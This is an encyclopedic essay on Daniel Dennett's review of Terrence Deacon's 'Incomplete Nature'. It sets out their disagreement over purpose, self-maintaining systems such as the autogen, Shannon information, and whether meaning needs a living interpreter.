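# Daniel Dennett's review of Terrence Deacon's "Incomplete Nature"

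## What Deacon and Dennett each believed about minds

In December 2013, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed *Incomplete Nature*, a 2011 book by the Berkeley anthropologist and neuroscientist Terrence Deacon, in the *Quarterly Review of Biology*. In the four-page review, titled "Aching Voids and Making Voids", Dennett wrote that the book had him "re-examining fundamental working assumptions", according to Omniorthogonal's 2014 blog post about the review, *romantic science or something missing*.

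Deacon argues in "Incomplete Nature" that purpose and meaning arise only in systems that maintain themselves. Dennett had long held that a mind is a kind of computer. Both men wanted to explain how matter, which has no aims, came to form creatures that have them.

### Deacon on what is missing

Deacon starts from the complaint that physicists and chemists explain events by what is present, such as particles, forces and energy, while much of what people care about depends on something absent. A word's meaning is not in its sound, and a purpose concerns something that does not exist yet and may never exist. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 157*, Deacon compared this problem to the trouble Western mathematicians had with zero. They needed a mark for nothing before they could build a number system that starts over at every ten, and he thinks scientists still lack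 the equivalent for purpose and meaning.

Deacon coined the word "ententional" for functions, purposes, meanings, thoughts and whatever else is "intrinsically incomplete", a phrase from his book quoted in Logan (2012), *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature*. The term is broader than what philosophers call intentionality, which is the property of being about something, as a belief or a sentence is. It also covers a heart, which is for pumping blood and can fail at that, though it is not about blood. Deacon groups hearts with beliefs because he thinks the aims of minds grew out of a simpler directedness in living chemistry.

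Deacon's favourite image is the hole in a wheel's hub. According to Laetus in Praesens' *Reintegration of a Remaindered World*, he published an essay with that title in 2006, drawing on a verse of the *Tao Te Ching*. The hole isn't usually counted as a part of the wheel, and it pushes nothing, but without it the axle would have nowhere to go. It matters because it permits some movements while the material around it rules out others.

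The claim that "absences cause things" is puzzling without a physical explanation, and Deacon bases his on the idea of constraint. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, define a constraint as a reduction in the degrees of freedom of a physical process, so that the process varies less than it otherwise could. Logan gives the example of the cylinder in a petrol engine. Burning vapour would otherwise expand in every direction, but the cylinder walls, which supply none of the energy, let it expand in only one, so the explosion drives a piston.

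One could object that "absence" is then just a showy name for the effect of solid walls. Deacon could reply that in a living body the walls keep changing. García-Valdecasas and Deacon point out that an organism constantly replaces its matter and energy while the pattern of constraints persists, so explaining why the organism is still there requires following that pattern. They also cite the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues, who point out that it takes constraints to get work out of energy and work to make constraints. A factory makes an engine's constraints, but an organism has to make its own, and the puzzle is how anything could have started doing so.

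### From a gas to the autogen

Deacon's answer has three levels, and he gets from each to the next by setting processes against each other.

Deacon calls the lowest level homeodynamics. A gas released in one corner of a sealed box spreads, without anything pushing it, until it is equally dense everywhere. The molecules keep moving, but their overall distribution no longer changes. Deacon thinks most change in the universe moves towards equilibrium in this way.

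Deacon calls the middle level morphodynamics. It covers processes that generate order, which other scientists call self-organisation. When a thin layer of oil is heated gently from below, heat passes upwards from molecule to molecule. Under stronger heating, the hot oil, being lighter, rises in some places while cooler oil sinks in others, and the layer sorts itself into a honeycomb of hexagonal convection cells. The cells form because orderly flow carries heat upwards faster than disorderly flow. They therefore speed up the loss of the temperature difference they depend on, just as a whirlpool over a plughole empties the bath sooner, using up the water that sustains it.

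In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) give three reasons why self-organisation cannot fully explain life, although many theorists over the last century hoped it would. First, self-organising processes use up what drives them. Second, their form comes from the outside disturbance and the properties of the material, so they have no real "self". Third, they cannot copy themselves. A convection cell, for example, can only stir up the fluid next to it.

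Life therefore has to use self-organisation and also keep it from burning out. Deacon calls the organisation that does this teleodynamics. In a teleodynamic system, the processes keep one another going, and so keep the whole going. His simplest case is the autogen, a hypothetical particle built rather like a virus but able to reproduce without a host. It combines two kinds of chemistry that are common in living things.

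The loop of reactions depends on catalysts, which are molecules that speed up a reaction without being changed by it. Catalyst A helps turn one kind of raw molecule into catalyst B, and B helps turn another kind into A, so more of either leads to more of the other and the reaction accelerates. Left alone, the loop uses up the raw molecules around it and slows down, and the remaining catalysts drift too far apart to help produce each other.

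Now suppose that one of these reactions also yields a by-product whose molecules fit together to form a hollow shell, as the proteins of a virus do. On its own, this process stops too. A growing shell depletes the surrounding fluid of these molecules until as many fall off as attach, and the shell may never close.

When the loop and the shell form in the same place, each supplies what the other lacks. The loop keeps producing the tiles that make up the shell, and because tiles are most plentiful where the loop runs fastest, shells tend to close around the catalysts. A closed shell keeps the catalysts packed together but shuts out raw molecules, so the loop stops while some of those molecules are still left outside. If heat or a knock later breaks the shell where raw molecules are plentiful, the catalysts spill out, the loop starts again, and new tiles form a new shell. If the contents spread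 a little before that happens, two shells may form instead of one, in which case the autogen has reproduced as well as repaired itself. If they spread too far, the catalysts no longer meet often enough and the autogen is gone for good.

Deacon dates function and purpose from this point because damage to an autogen sets off the reactions that rebuild it. A disturbed convection cell may also settle back into shape, but only if an outside source keeps heating it. The autogen's shell can be said to have a function, which is to keep the catalysts together. A leaky shell can also be called a bad one, judged by the autogen's own survival, without a designer or onlooker to set the standard. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that a disposition whose effects include its own continued existence can benefit from those effects or be harmed by their absence. The mended whole towards which a broken autogen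 moves does not yet exist, so it is the sort of thing with which Deacon began.

How much this proves is open to dispute. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, suspected that where the terminology was heaviest it "often masked the begging of questions". The autogen illustrates the worry, since a chemist could describe its whole cycle of breaking and closing without the word "benefit" and would predict the same reactions. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reply that the difference between persisting and dissolving exists in the chemistry whether or not anyone describes it. That seems right, but it does not quite settle whether persisting is *good for* something so simple. They add that an autogen has no cognition or experience.

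Deacon called the autogen a thought experiment that a laboratory could in principle carry out, not a claim about the first organism, and he acknowledged in the interview that no one had carried it out. García-Valdecasas and Deacon do not count it as alive in the way a cell is, because it does nothing while its shell is closed. In the book, as Logan quotes it, Deacon says that he is not trying to explain the origin of life and that he wants "to get clear about the principles". The autogen therefore shows at most that a minimal kind of purpose could arise from ordinary chemistry. That is still much more than most discussions of emergence offer, because a chemist could check each step.

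### Dennett on what computers taught us

Dennett thought computation already gave scientists the tool they needed to explain minds. He argued in *The Computational Perspective* that nobody, including Descartes and Leibniz, had any model of how a physical thing could think until computers provided one. His position has several parts, which a chess program can help distinguish.

Suppose that your bishop attacks a chess program's queen and the program detects the threat. A pattern of electrical charges in the machine now represents that threat because an attack on the queen produces the pattern, and the pattern leads to a move that saves the queen. The same program on a different machine would use different charges in the same role. Functionalism is the view that all mental states work like this. A mental state is defined by what it does, so anything with a state that fills the same role has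 the same mental state, whether it consists of neurons or silicon. Dennett compared software with Mozart's Haffner Symphony, which needs some physical form, such as a score, performance or recording, but no particular one.

Computationalism is a further claim about what fills the roles, namely that minds are information-processing systems, a kind of computer. A functionalist could deny this, for example by holding that only some peculiar chemistry could play the role of a pain. Dennett accepted both functionalism and computationalism.

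Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction. It is one of three ways to predict a game-playing program's next move. From what Dennett called the physical stance, you would trace every current through the circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, you would read the code and assume that it runs as its programmers intended. From the intentional stance, you would treat the program as a rational player who knows the rules and wants to win, and expect the move such a player would make. Only the intentional stance is useful during a game against a good program.

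Dennett thought beliefs and desires were more than a handy fiction. He said the intentional stance works because it picks out robust, highly predictive patterns that we cannot see from lower down. A physiologist can explain how blood reddens a man's face, but to explain why he is blushing now, you have to mention that he thinks a woman knows something he would rather she didn't. Dennett was more guarded about evolution. He allowed that one can treat natural selection as an agent with aims, but only as a useful shorthand.

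### Competence without comprehension

Dennett drew on Darwin and on Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, to explain how understanding could arise in minds built from mindless parts. Tufts University's list of his papers includes "Darwin's 'strange inversion of reasoning'" from 2009 and "Turing's 'Strange Inversion of Reasoning'" from 2013, the year of the review.

Dennett summed up what Darwin and Turing had shown as "competence without comprehension". Darwin showed that variation and selection can produce excellent designs without anyone understanding them, though people had long assumed that good design requires a designer who does. Turing showed how to break any calculation in arithmetic into steps so simple that a machine can carry them out without knowing what numbers are, which people had also thought necessary. Prospect's review of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and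 Back* gives the example of a kingfisher, which allows for the bending of light in water when it dives for a fish but knows nothing about refraction.

On this picture, selection accumulates small competences, none of which includes an understanding of the larger job it serves, until the whole does something that deserves to be called comprehension. A hostile essay in The New Atlantis (2017) describes this view as an attempt to "reduce mind and nature alike to a computational system". Dennett would hardly have denied the part about nature. He said in *The Computational Perspective* that growth, repair and reproduction were once as mysterious as thought, and that at a very fundamental level they too are "basically computational".

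Dennett thought the best explanation of how trillions of parts produce orderly growth is the algorithms they follow. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a writer on minds and machines. A computer keeps running because it is printing the digits of pi, which never end, since pi is irrational. You could not learn this from an inventory of the hardware. Dennett thought living things are full of such patterns and that a lifeless planet would have none. For example, DNA sequences persist because organisms copy and repair them, and the same sequence could exist as marks in ink.

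The word "computational" is the weak point in Dennett's view. He admitted that the idea is murky and that almost any process can be viewed as computational. He advised against trying to define it and judged the computational view by whether it proved fruitful. That is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it makes "growth is computation" more a recommendation about how to study growth than a discovery about what growth is. Someone like Deacon can accept that the recommendation has been fruitful and still ask what it leaves out.

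### Common ground

Deacon and Dennett were both naturalists who rejected souls, vital forces and the idea that the future can cause the present. Both also kept purpose in biology when many biologists were wary of it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas recall the biologist Colin Pittendrigh's advice that one can say a sea turtle swims to the beach *and* lays its eggs, without saying it swims there *in order to* lay them. Deacon thinks this avoids the subject. Dennett also accepted teleology, or explanation by purposes, and Prospect quotes him as saying that "Darwin didn't extinguish teleology; he naturalised it". They disagreed about whether purpose or natural selection came first. Dennett thought natural selection gives organisms their reasons, but Deacon argues that selection needs things that already work to maintain and reproduce themselves, so some purpose must have existed before selection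 could start.

They also described life in the same physical terms. Dennett said that designed things are "bulwarks against the second law of thermodynamics", the law that order tends to decay, and that they fend off their own dissolution. That description also fits Deacon's autogen. But Dennett applied it to "all living things, and also to all artifacts", while Deacon would apply it only to living things. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at a temperature someone else chose and does nothing to keep itself in existence.

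## What Dennett's review praised and resisted

Dennett placed Deacon's book in a long-running debate between people who are content treating minds and organisms as machines and those who feel this leaves out something important. That feeling is the "aching void" of the review's title. The title's other phrase, "making voids", is presumably a pun on Deacon's theory that living things make the constraints, and so the absences, that keep them alive.

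### The Enlightenment and the Romantics

In a passage that the Omniorthogonal blogger quotes in *Romantic Science (or, something missing is missing)* (2014), Dennett rejected "reductionism" and "holism" as names for the two sides, with a "fie!" for each, and decided that "Enlightenment" and "Romanticism" came "pretty close".

Dennett put Darwin and Turing on the Enlightenment side, along with the biologists Richard Dawkins, Francis Crick and E. O. Wilson, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, the physicist Steven Weinberg, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. He also included Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who designed a model of the simplest possible living cell. Dennett put himself on this side too, next to the futurist Raymond Kurzweil, "in spite of our antagonisms". Kurzweil is best known for predicting a "singularity", when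 machines will far outstrip human intelligence. Dennett's essay "The singularity–an urban legend?" was published two years later.

The Romantic side includes the early evolutionists George Romanes and James Mark Baldwin and the anarchist naturalist Peter Kropotkin. Its more recent scientists are the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, Stuart Kauffman, the physicist Roger Penrose, the chemist Ilya Prigogine, and Rupert Sheldrake, who believes that "morphic fields" influence the growth and behaviour of living things. Its philosophers include John Haugeland, Evan Thompson, Alicia Juarrero, John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel.

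The blogger doubted that Varela and Gould would have liked being on the same team as Sheldrake, and argued that it is wrong to lump the Romantics together because, even if they all feel the same void, they fill it with different things. That seems right. Penrose looks for the missing ingredient in physics that no computer could simulate, Searle in the biology of the brain, and Sheldrake in his fields, so refuting one of them would not refute the other two. The blogger's own name for the opposing team, "greedy mechanistic reductionists", is no better, since "greedy reductionism" was Dennett's term for a kind of reductionism he opposed.

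Dennett doesn't sort the camps by whether their members think minds are computers, either. He puts Edelman on the Enlightenment team, though in a 2013 talk in Oxford he named Edelman among the good scientists who deny that brains are computers. Fodor, who spent much of his career arguing that thinking is computation in a "language of thought", is a Romantic.

Attitudes to natural selection fit the lists rather better. Edelman explained the brain by a kind of selection among groups of neurons, while Fodor co-wrote *What Darwin Got Wrong*. By this test Deacon, who puts purpose before selection, leans towards the Romantics. The test is imperfect, though, since Romanes, for example, was Darwin's friend and protégé.

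### Dennett's answer to Evan Thompson

Dennett had already encountered a theory like Deacon's in Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007), and it had not impressed him. Thompson had worked at Dennett's research centre at Tufts in 1990–91. His book draws on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's idea that a living thing is a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts and boundary. For example, a cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together.

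Dennett titled his commentary on Thompson's book *Shall we tango? No, but thanks for asking* (2011). He praised Thompson's "formidable" scholarship and said he had learned a lot, but he found the ideas "not really all that revolutionary". According to Thompson's *Reply to Commentaries* (2011), Dennett also wrote that autopoiesis was virtually the same theory as Gánti's, that both were a deeper version of the old theory that cells are the units of life, and that neither would tell a mainstream cell biologist much that was new.

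Thompson thought this missed the problem. According to the old theory, organisms consist of cells and every cell comes from another cell. The theory doesn't explain what organisation makes a cell an individual, or how such an organisation could assemble itself from simpler processes. Thompson also accused Dennett of the familiar ploy of graciously acknowledging a rival view, claiming to have allowed for it already, and then carrying on as before.

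The exchange makes the division into two camps seem even odder, because if autopoiesis and Gánti's model are virtually the same theory, it is hard to see why Gánti belongs to the Enlightenment and Maturana and Varela to the Romantics. The difference may be temperamental. Thompson recalls that Varela saw himself as a radical Chilean contesting an Anglo orthodoxy, and Dennett tended to bristle at people who announced revolutions.

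Deacon's autogen is an attempt to fill the gap that Thompson described. In 2011 Dennett wrote as though earlier biologists had understood the matter well enough, but two years later Deacon's book on the same problem led him to re-examine his working assumptions.

### Deacon and Dennett in Stockbridge

Between the commentary and the review, Dennett and Deacon spent three days together at a workshop called "Moving Naturalism Forward". The cosmologist Sean Carroll held it in October 2012 for a small group of scientists and philosophers at an inn in Stockbridge, Massachusetts. Preposterous Universe's *Moving Naturalism Forward* defines naturalism as the view that the natural world is the only one there is and that reason and observation are the way to study it. The participants all accepted naturalism, so they could argue about what else to believe.

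The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took part in the workshop and kept notes. He reports in *From the naturalism workshop, part I* (2012) that the philosopher Alex Rosenberg was happy with the computational theory of the mind, the physicist Simon DeDeo accepted it uneasily, and Deacon rejected it outright, though without any "mystical woo". Deacon introduced the session on evolution and emergence. He asked how living systems came to hold off the decay that the second law of thermodynamics predicts, and argued that Shannon's measure of information was not enough to explain this.

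Pigliucci's impression was that Dennett had "quite a bit of sympathy with Deacon's ideas". But Dennett wanted to explain such systems by processes that were already partly Darwinian, so his old difference with Deacon remained.

Dennett and Deacon agreed on other questions. Dennett defended the word "design" in biology against Dawkins and the biologist Jerry Coyne, arguing that biologists do ask what a wing or a behaviour is *for*. Deacon accepted purpose in the same sense. Weinberg insisted that every higher level of description reduces to the lowest, although he conceded that nobody could derive biology from physics. A year later Dennett put Dawkins and Weinberg on his own team and Deacon's natural allies on the other, which suggests that the teams reflect old loyalties more than agreement on particular questions.

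One of Dennett's examples in Stockbridge shows both why he liked Deacon's approach and where he would stop agreeing with it. Suppose we found intelligent aliens with a chemistry quite unlike ours. They would presumably also face scarcity and have things to trade, and these constraints might lead them to an economy much like ours, though we should expect a different one if the lower levels of nature fixed everything above them. Deacon could welcome this as a case in which constraints matter more than ingredients. Dennett could also conclude, as Deacon would not, that perhaps a mind doesn't need the chemistry of living things, since an economy doesn't need ours.

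### "Very important", but wrong

In the Oxford talk, which he gave before the review came out, Dennett defended the claim that the brain is a computer. He said he had long been "inoculated" against romantic science, by which he meant the tradition of Maturana, Varela and Thompson. He admired Deacon's earlier book on language and the brain, *The Symbolic Species*, and called Deacon the most thought-provoking critic he had come across lately. He did not find *Incomplete Nature* an easy read, but he had decided it was "a very important book even though I don't agree with it at all".

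At first sight this clashes with the review, because someone who doesn't agree with a book at all has no obvious reason to re-examine his fundamental assumptions because of it. A change of mind between the two can't explain the clash, since Dennett mentioned in the talk that the review was already on its way and under embargo until December.

I think the simplest answer would be that "at all" was an exaggeration.

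In the same talk, Dennett agreed with Deacon that cognitive scientists rely on Shannon's theory to explain meaning, which it does not do, and that AI researchers put off questions about energy and self-repair. But the two statements can also fit together as they stand, because someone can be sure that a conclusion is false and still learn a good deal from finding out which premise to give up. Almost everyone rejects Zeno's conclusion that Achilles can never catch the tortoise, yet mathematicians had to rethink infinity to say what was wrong with his argument.

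Dennett seems to have still believed that minds are computers. He told the audience that brains, unlike pumps or factories, take information in and give control out, so "of course, they're computers". But he seems to have begun to doubt whether they are much like the computers that engineers build, and to question which features of living things a theorist can safely ignore. Deacon was not the only source of these doubts, since Dennett credited several other researchers with similar ideas about neurons.

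The Omniorthogonal blogger went further and wrote that the book had shifted Dennett's views in the Romantic direction. That is the blogger's interpretation. Dennett wrote of "re-examining fundamental working assumptions," which doesn't imply that he abandoned them. Even so, he conceded more to Deacon than he had to Thompson, even though Deacon denied the central claim of Dennett's career.

### Other reviewers and the question of credit

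Some of the book's admirers liked it for the conclusion that Dennett rejected. Raymond Tallis, a British critic of computational theories of mind, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Deacon "demolishes" them. His review, excerpted on the book's website, picked out Deacon's remark that a computer's apparent agency is only "the displaced agency of some human designer". In Oxford, Dennett called Tallis "the poor man's John Searle", and then apologised. Kauffman, another of Dennett's Romantics, called the book "stunningly original" in an endorsement on the same website.

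Other reviewers were much less kind. Fodor admitted in the London Review of Books that he began skipping parts of the book, and then skipped a lot. The philosopher Colin McGinn, writing in the New York Review of Books, called Deacon's prose style "abominable". Segall (2012), in *Deacon's Incomplete Nature (con't.)*, quotes McGinn's verdict with some sympathy after reading the first ninety pages. Thompson was milder about the writing in his review, but he complained that Deacon had failed to cite books that clearly influenced him, including *Mind in Life*, and had exaggerated his differences from Varela.

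The complaint about credit became a formal dispute. Juarrero accused Deacon of plagiarising her 1999 book *Dynamics in Action*, which also explains purposeful action through self-organisation and constraint. His university, Berkeley, investigated and exonerated him.

That settled the charge of misconduct, but not whether Deacon had said enough about earlier work. He disagreed with his predecessors because he did not think self-organisation was enough. He also objected that Maturana and Varela made the self-creating organism a starting point, so that its origin was "merely taken for granted". Segall replied that Deacon had overlooked Varela's later work, especially a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber on much the same problem. The autogen's pairing of two self-organising processes is specific enough to count as Deacon's own, but a longer discussion of Varela would have made it easier to see what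 was new.

Dennett's list of Romantics includes both Juarrero and Thompson. If their ideas were close enough to Deacon's to start a dispute over credit, why did Dennett find new arguments in Deacon's book and so few in Thompson's?

Part of the answer may be that Deacon argued in a way Dennett respected. Deacon devotes a chapter to homunculi, the parts of a theory that secretly have the understanding the theory was meant to explain. They are named after the little man whom a careless theorist imagines inside the head, watching what the eyes send in. Dennett had been exposing homunculi for decades, and he thought a theorist could get rid of them only by replacing each with a team of stupider parts, until the parts needed no understanding. Deacon accepted this rule and accused Dennett's side of breaking it, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint that machines lack some special essence of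 life.

### Deacon's response

Deacon does not seem to have published a reply to the review. The nearest thing to one is a tribute he paid after Dennett died in April 2024, at the start of a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin. Levin and Dennett had written the 2020 essay "Cognition all the way down" together. Segall (2025) reports in *Goals Go All the Way Down* that both men praised Dennett for keeping philosophy close to the scientific evidence, and that Deacon valued the clarity of Dennett's views because it had helped him sharpen his own alternative.

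The rest of the conversation suggests that Deacon had not moved closer to Dennett's position in the meantime. He was still wary of being grouped with some of the others on Dennett's list, and he worried that Levin's account of how embryos take shape came too close to Sheldrake's morphic fields. When Levin described simple chemical networks that can learn, and took their learning as a sign that they have goals, Deacon asked who the beneficiary was. In his view, nothing can go well or badly in a system unless it goes well or badly for someone or something.

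## Whether information needs a living interpreter

When Deacon asked Levin who the beneficiary was, he was also raising his main question about information, which is who it is for. Engineers measure information without asking this. Dennett thought information could be for a machine as well as for a frog or a person, while Deacon thought it had to be for something that could itself fare well or badly.

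### What a bit measures

The engineers' measure of information comes from Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs who wanted to know how much a telephone line could carry. In 1948 he proposed measuring a message by how improbable it was before it arrived. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If eight messages are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/8 and carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one message from the eight. The number of bits does not depend on what the messages mean.

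Rarer messages carry more bits. Shannon's formula for the average bits per message, H = −Σ p log₂ p, multiplies each message's bits by its probability and adds up the results. If one of the eight messages arrives half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the average falls from three bits to about 2.4, because you can often guess what is coming.

This formula uses only probabilities, so a false battle order can carry as many bits as a true one. It leaves out semantic information, which is information in the everyday sense that is about something and can be wrong. In the second part of his essay *Shannon-Boltzmann-Darwin*, Deacon (2008) gives the example of a typo in a manuscript. The typo is noise to a reader who wants to know what the author meant, but an employer thinking of hiring the typist can learn something from it.

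In the first part of the essay, Deacon argues that Shannon had to ignore interpretation to get a definite number, since people can interpret one signal in many ways. A detective might work out from the dirt on a boot where its owner has been, or only that the owner never cleans his boots. Deacon therefore doesn't consider Shannon's omission a mistake.

Deacon thinks physics supplies part of what is missing. An antenna pointed at the sky picks up a random hiss. If a regular pulse appears in the hiss, something outside has probably done work on the signal, and an astronomer can ask what. Similarly, you can learn from a silent burglar alarm because a burglar would have set it off. Shannon's formula has the same form as the one physicists use for entropy, their measure of disorder. But Deacon (2015), in *Steps to a theory of reference & significance in information*, quotes the physicist E. T.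 Jaynes's warning that a shared formula does not by itself connect the two subjects. Deacon proposes that they are connected because every signal needs a physical medium, and a medium rarely leaves its most probable state unless something acts on it.

All this makes a signal usable as evidence, but somebody still has to use it. Deacon's example is the mark a signet ring leaves in wax. Physically, the mark is just a dent, and it stands for the ring's owner only because somebody interprets it that way.

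### The homunculi in Shannon's diagram

In his Oxford talk, Dennett reported that Deacon finds the flaw in Shannon's theory "right at the outset", in the diagram of a sender and a receiver joined by a channel. Dennett called the sender and receiver "embarrassing homunculi", cooperative agents who already understand messages, and admitted that nobody had really worked out how to explain them away.

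Deacon is kinder to Shannon in his 2008 essay than Dennett's paraphrase suggests. He writes that Shannon's analysis "has stood the test of time" as a way to measure how much a medium can carry. The mistake he describes comes later, when someone explains what makes the dent in the wax a sign by saying that a mind interprets it. That is true, but it doesn't explain interpretation, which was what needed explaining. Looking inside the interpreter's head doesn't help either, because it contains only more signals, in neurons instead of wax.

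Still, Dennett's stronger version has some basis in how bits are counted. To say that a message carries three bits, you have to know that it was one of eight possible messages, and Deacon points out that the sender and receiver must share the set of options in advance. A telephone engineer can leave that to the customers. A neuroscientist who counts the bits in a frog's optic nerve also needs a list of alternatives, and the neuroscientist, rather than the frog, has usually drawn it up.

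Deacon has a similar complaint about genetics. Dickins, commenting on a 2021 article by Deacon, reports his claim that genetic information lost its aboutness when biologists redescribed it as a pattern to copy and counted the copying as interpretation. It would be odd to say that a photocopier interprets a recipe by copying it.

### The clerk and the vending machine

Dennett agreed that the theory must not depend on unexplained agents, but he had long assumed that a computer could take their place. He argued that "sender" and "receiver" name roles, as "sales clerk" does. Machines can fill roles, and shopkeepers can replace clerks with vending machines "with no loss". He concluded that a computer can be the receiver, so information doesn't need a living interpreter. Dennett told his audience that he still found this very plausible.

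Elsewhere in the talk he described engineers who had done just this. The builders of an early speech-recognition system did not know how to make it guess phonemes, the individual speech sounds that make up words, from a picture of the sound. They hired a phonologist to make the guesses by looking at the pictures, without hearing anything. Later they replaced the phonologist with a program.

Deacon denies that machines of this kind can fill the receiver's role. A vending machine exchanges cans for money, but it has no use for the money. If it accepts a metal washer, its owner, not the machine, loses the price of a drink. "With no loss" is true of the shop's takings, but it leaves out the clerk, who was there to earn a living. In the first part of his essay, Deacon calls the usual idea of a machine's function "entirely parasitic on human mentality". When the bolts in an engine work loose, its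 parts still obey the same laws of physics, but their new movements count as a failure because of what people wanted the engine to do.

Deacon thinks a living thing's mistakes are different. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a sweetener it can't digest, as it would towards sugar. It spends energy and gets none back, and if it keeps doing so it will die. This is a mistake whether or not it disappoints anyone else. Deacon therefore treats interpretation as a kind of work. A difference in the surroundings becomes information for a system when the system responds in a way that affects whether it keeps going.

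The comparison with clerks can't settle whether information needs a living interpreter, because the answer depends on what the receiver's role requires. If a receiver only has to turn signals into suitable actions, many machines qualify, but a vending machine doesn't if the receiver must also have something at stake. Deacon needs an independent reason to include this second requirement, as Dennett does to leave it out.

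Dennett later came closer to defining information in terms of a beneficiary. According to the Christian Research Institute's *Dennett's Project*, his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* defines semantic information as "design worth getting". Deacon would ask who it is worth getting for. Dennett would count more things as beneficiaries than Deacon would, since he said in Oxford that a cold virus is good for nothing except itself, though it isn't alive and has no metabolism. Deacon could answer that a virus is copied only by a living cell, while an autogen is meant to copy itself.

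### A coin machine in Panama

Philosophers often discuss this dispute as one about original and derived intentionality. In the Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines*, Dennett explained that a map of Dublin is about the city's streets and *War and Peace* is partly about Napoleon. Many people think the intentionality, or aboutness, of such things is only derived, meaning that it comes from the people who make and use them, whereas thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anything else. Deacon accepts both kinds but traces the original kind to simple self-maintaining systems, while Dennett thought that nothing has original intentionality.

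Dennett argued for this in a 1987 essay, "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", using the example of a "two-bitser", a coin-checking device in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state he calls Q, which "means" that it has accepted a genuine US quarter. Some metal slugs also put it into state Q, and those cases count as mistakes.

Now somebody ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a US quarter. The same objects still put the device into the same physical state, but its new owners want quarter-balboas, so a US quarter now counts as a slug. Only the intentions of the people around the device determine which of its responses are errors.

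Deacon could have told this story himself, but he would not take Dennett's next step, which was to apply "precisely the same morals" to human beings. Dennett imagined a tribe who say "glug" when they meet an explosive gas in their marshes. The gas has always been methane. He asked whether they would be making a mistake if a visitor showed them acetylene, a related gas, and they called it glug. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done settles whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that family. Dennett thought there was no fact about what the tribe really meant, though many philosophers would still look for one. Likewise, there is no fact about what state Q means apart from what people use the device for.

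### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's other story is an answer to the possible objection that the tribe at least mean something of their own, however vague, while the coin machine means nothing. In it, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until then. Something has to power and protect the capsule for about four hundred years. You could install it in one good spot, but the spot may not stay good, so you put it inside a large robot that can look for energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee everything the robot will meet, including other people's robots with sleepers of their own, so you design it to make its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for you.

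Anyone who believes in derived intentionality should say that the robot has only that kind, because all its aims come from yours. Dennett pointed out that Richard Dawkins describes people in much the same way, as "survival machines" that natural selection built to carry their genes into the future. If the robot's aims are derived because somebody designed it to protect something else, then so are ours, and "our own intentionality is exactly like that of the robot". In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being "dumfounded" that philosophers dismissed this view as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

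Deacon can accept the biology but reject the conclusion. The robot can get a purpose from its owner because the owner has purposes. Natural selection has none; organisms can do well or badly, Deacon writes, "but evolution just occurs". Dennett himself said that when we try to read Mother Nature's mind, "there is no text to be interpreted", so it is hard to see how natural selection could have given us our aims in the way the owner gave the robot its purpose.

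Deacon can also use the autogen to argue that a leaky shell is bad for an autogen even when it is the only autogen in the world and there are no variants for selection to act on. If that is right, some norms are older than selection and can't come from it. Dennett could refuse to call the leak "bad" at that stage and say only that leaky autogens don't last. He would then have to explain why the word becomes appropriate once there are many autogens and some leave more copies than others.

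Deacon also objects to philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who explain what a state means by how selection shaped it. Past success may explain why an organism has a certain response, but the response is about present conditions. A mutation starts as a copying error and may be useful when it first appears, before it has any history of success. The coin machine supports Deacon here, since moving it to Panama changed its function without giving it a new past.

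But if history doesn't matter, the robot is a problem for Deacon. A machine that has to find its own energy and repair its own damage for four centuries seems to have something at stake, regardless of who built it or why. Deacon could reply that its parts don't produce and maintain one another, as an organism's do. That would be true of most robots one can imagine, but a better engineer might build one whose parts do. Dennett's story therefore doesn't show that our intentionality is borrowed, but it does make it harder to claim that a robot's must be.

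### Fodor's charge of circularity

In the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor complained of "more than a whiff of circularity" because he thought Deacon had assumed what he set out to explain. Deacon hopes to explain aboutness in terms of function. But if a mechanism has a function, it is *supposed* to do something, and saying so already describes it as directed at a result it may never reach. If that is a form of aboutness, Deacon's explanation assumes aboutness from the start.

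The best reply is to describe a simple case without using words like "sign" or "false" until the end. Suppose the raw molecules that an autogen needs tend to stick to its shell and weaken it. The shell will then break more often where those molecules are plentiful and the catalysts can rebuild it. If another molecule of similar shape also sticks, the shell will sometimes break where there is nothing to rebuild it with, and the autogen will fall apart. All of this is chemistry, but Deacon can now say that the weakening is a sign of raw molecules because it helps the autogen persist when they are present, and that the sign is false when the other molecule causes it.

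This is not circular, since the aboutness comes last. Fodor could still say that "false" is just our name for a shell that broke in an unlucky place, which is the old doubt about whether persisting is good for an autogen. A version of the "glug" problem also remains. The weakened shell could be a sign of raw molecules, of raw molecules in sufficient numbers, or of a place where an autogen can rebuild itself, and the autogen's survival doesn't favour any one of these descriptions. Having something at stake may explain how there can be errors at all, but not exactly what an error is about. Deacon allows for some of this when he writes that no correspondence between an organism and its surroundings is fully precise.

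Fodor agreed with Deacon that computations in themselves aren't about anything. He doubted that they need an interpreter to be about something, and suggested that they might instead need the right causal connections with the world. He wrote that a computer can't think about the weather, but maybe a robot could, if the computer were properly embedded in the robot and the robot in the world.

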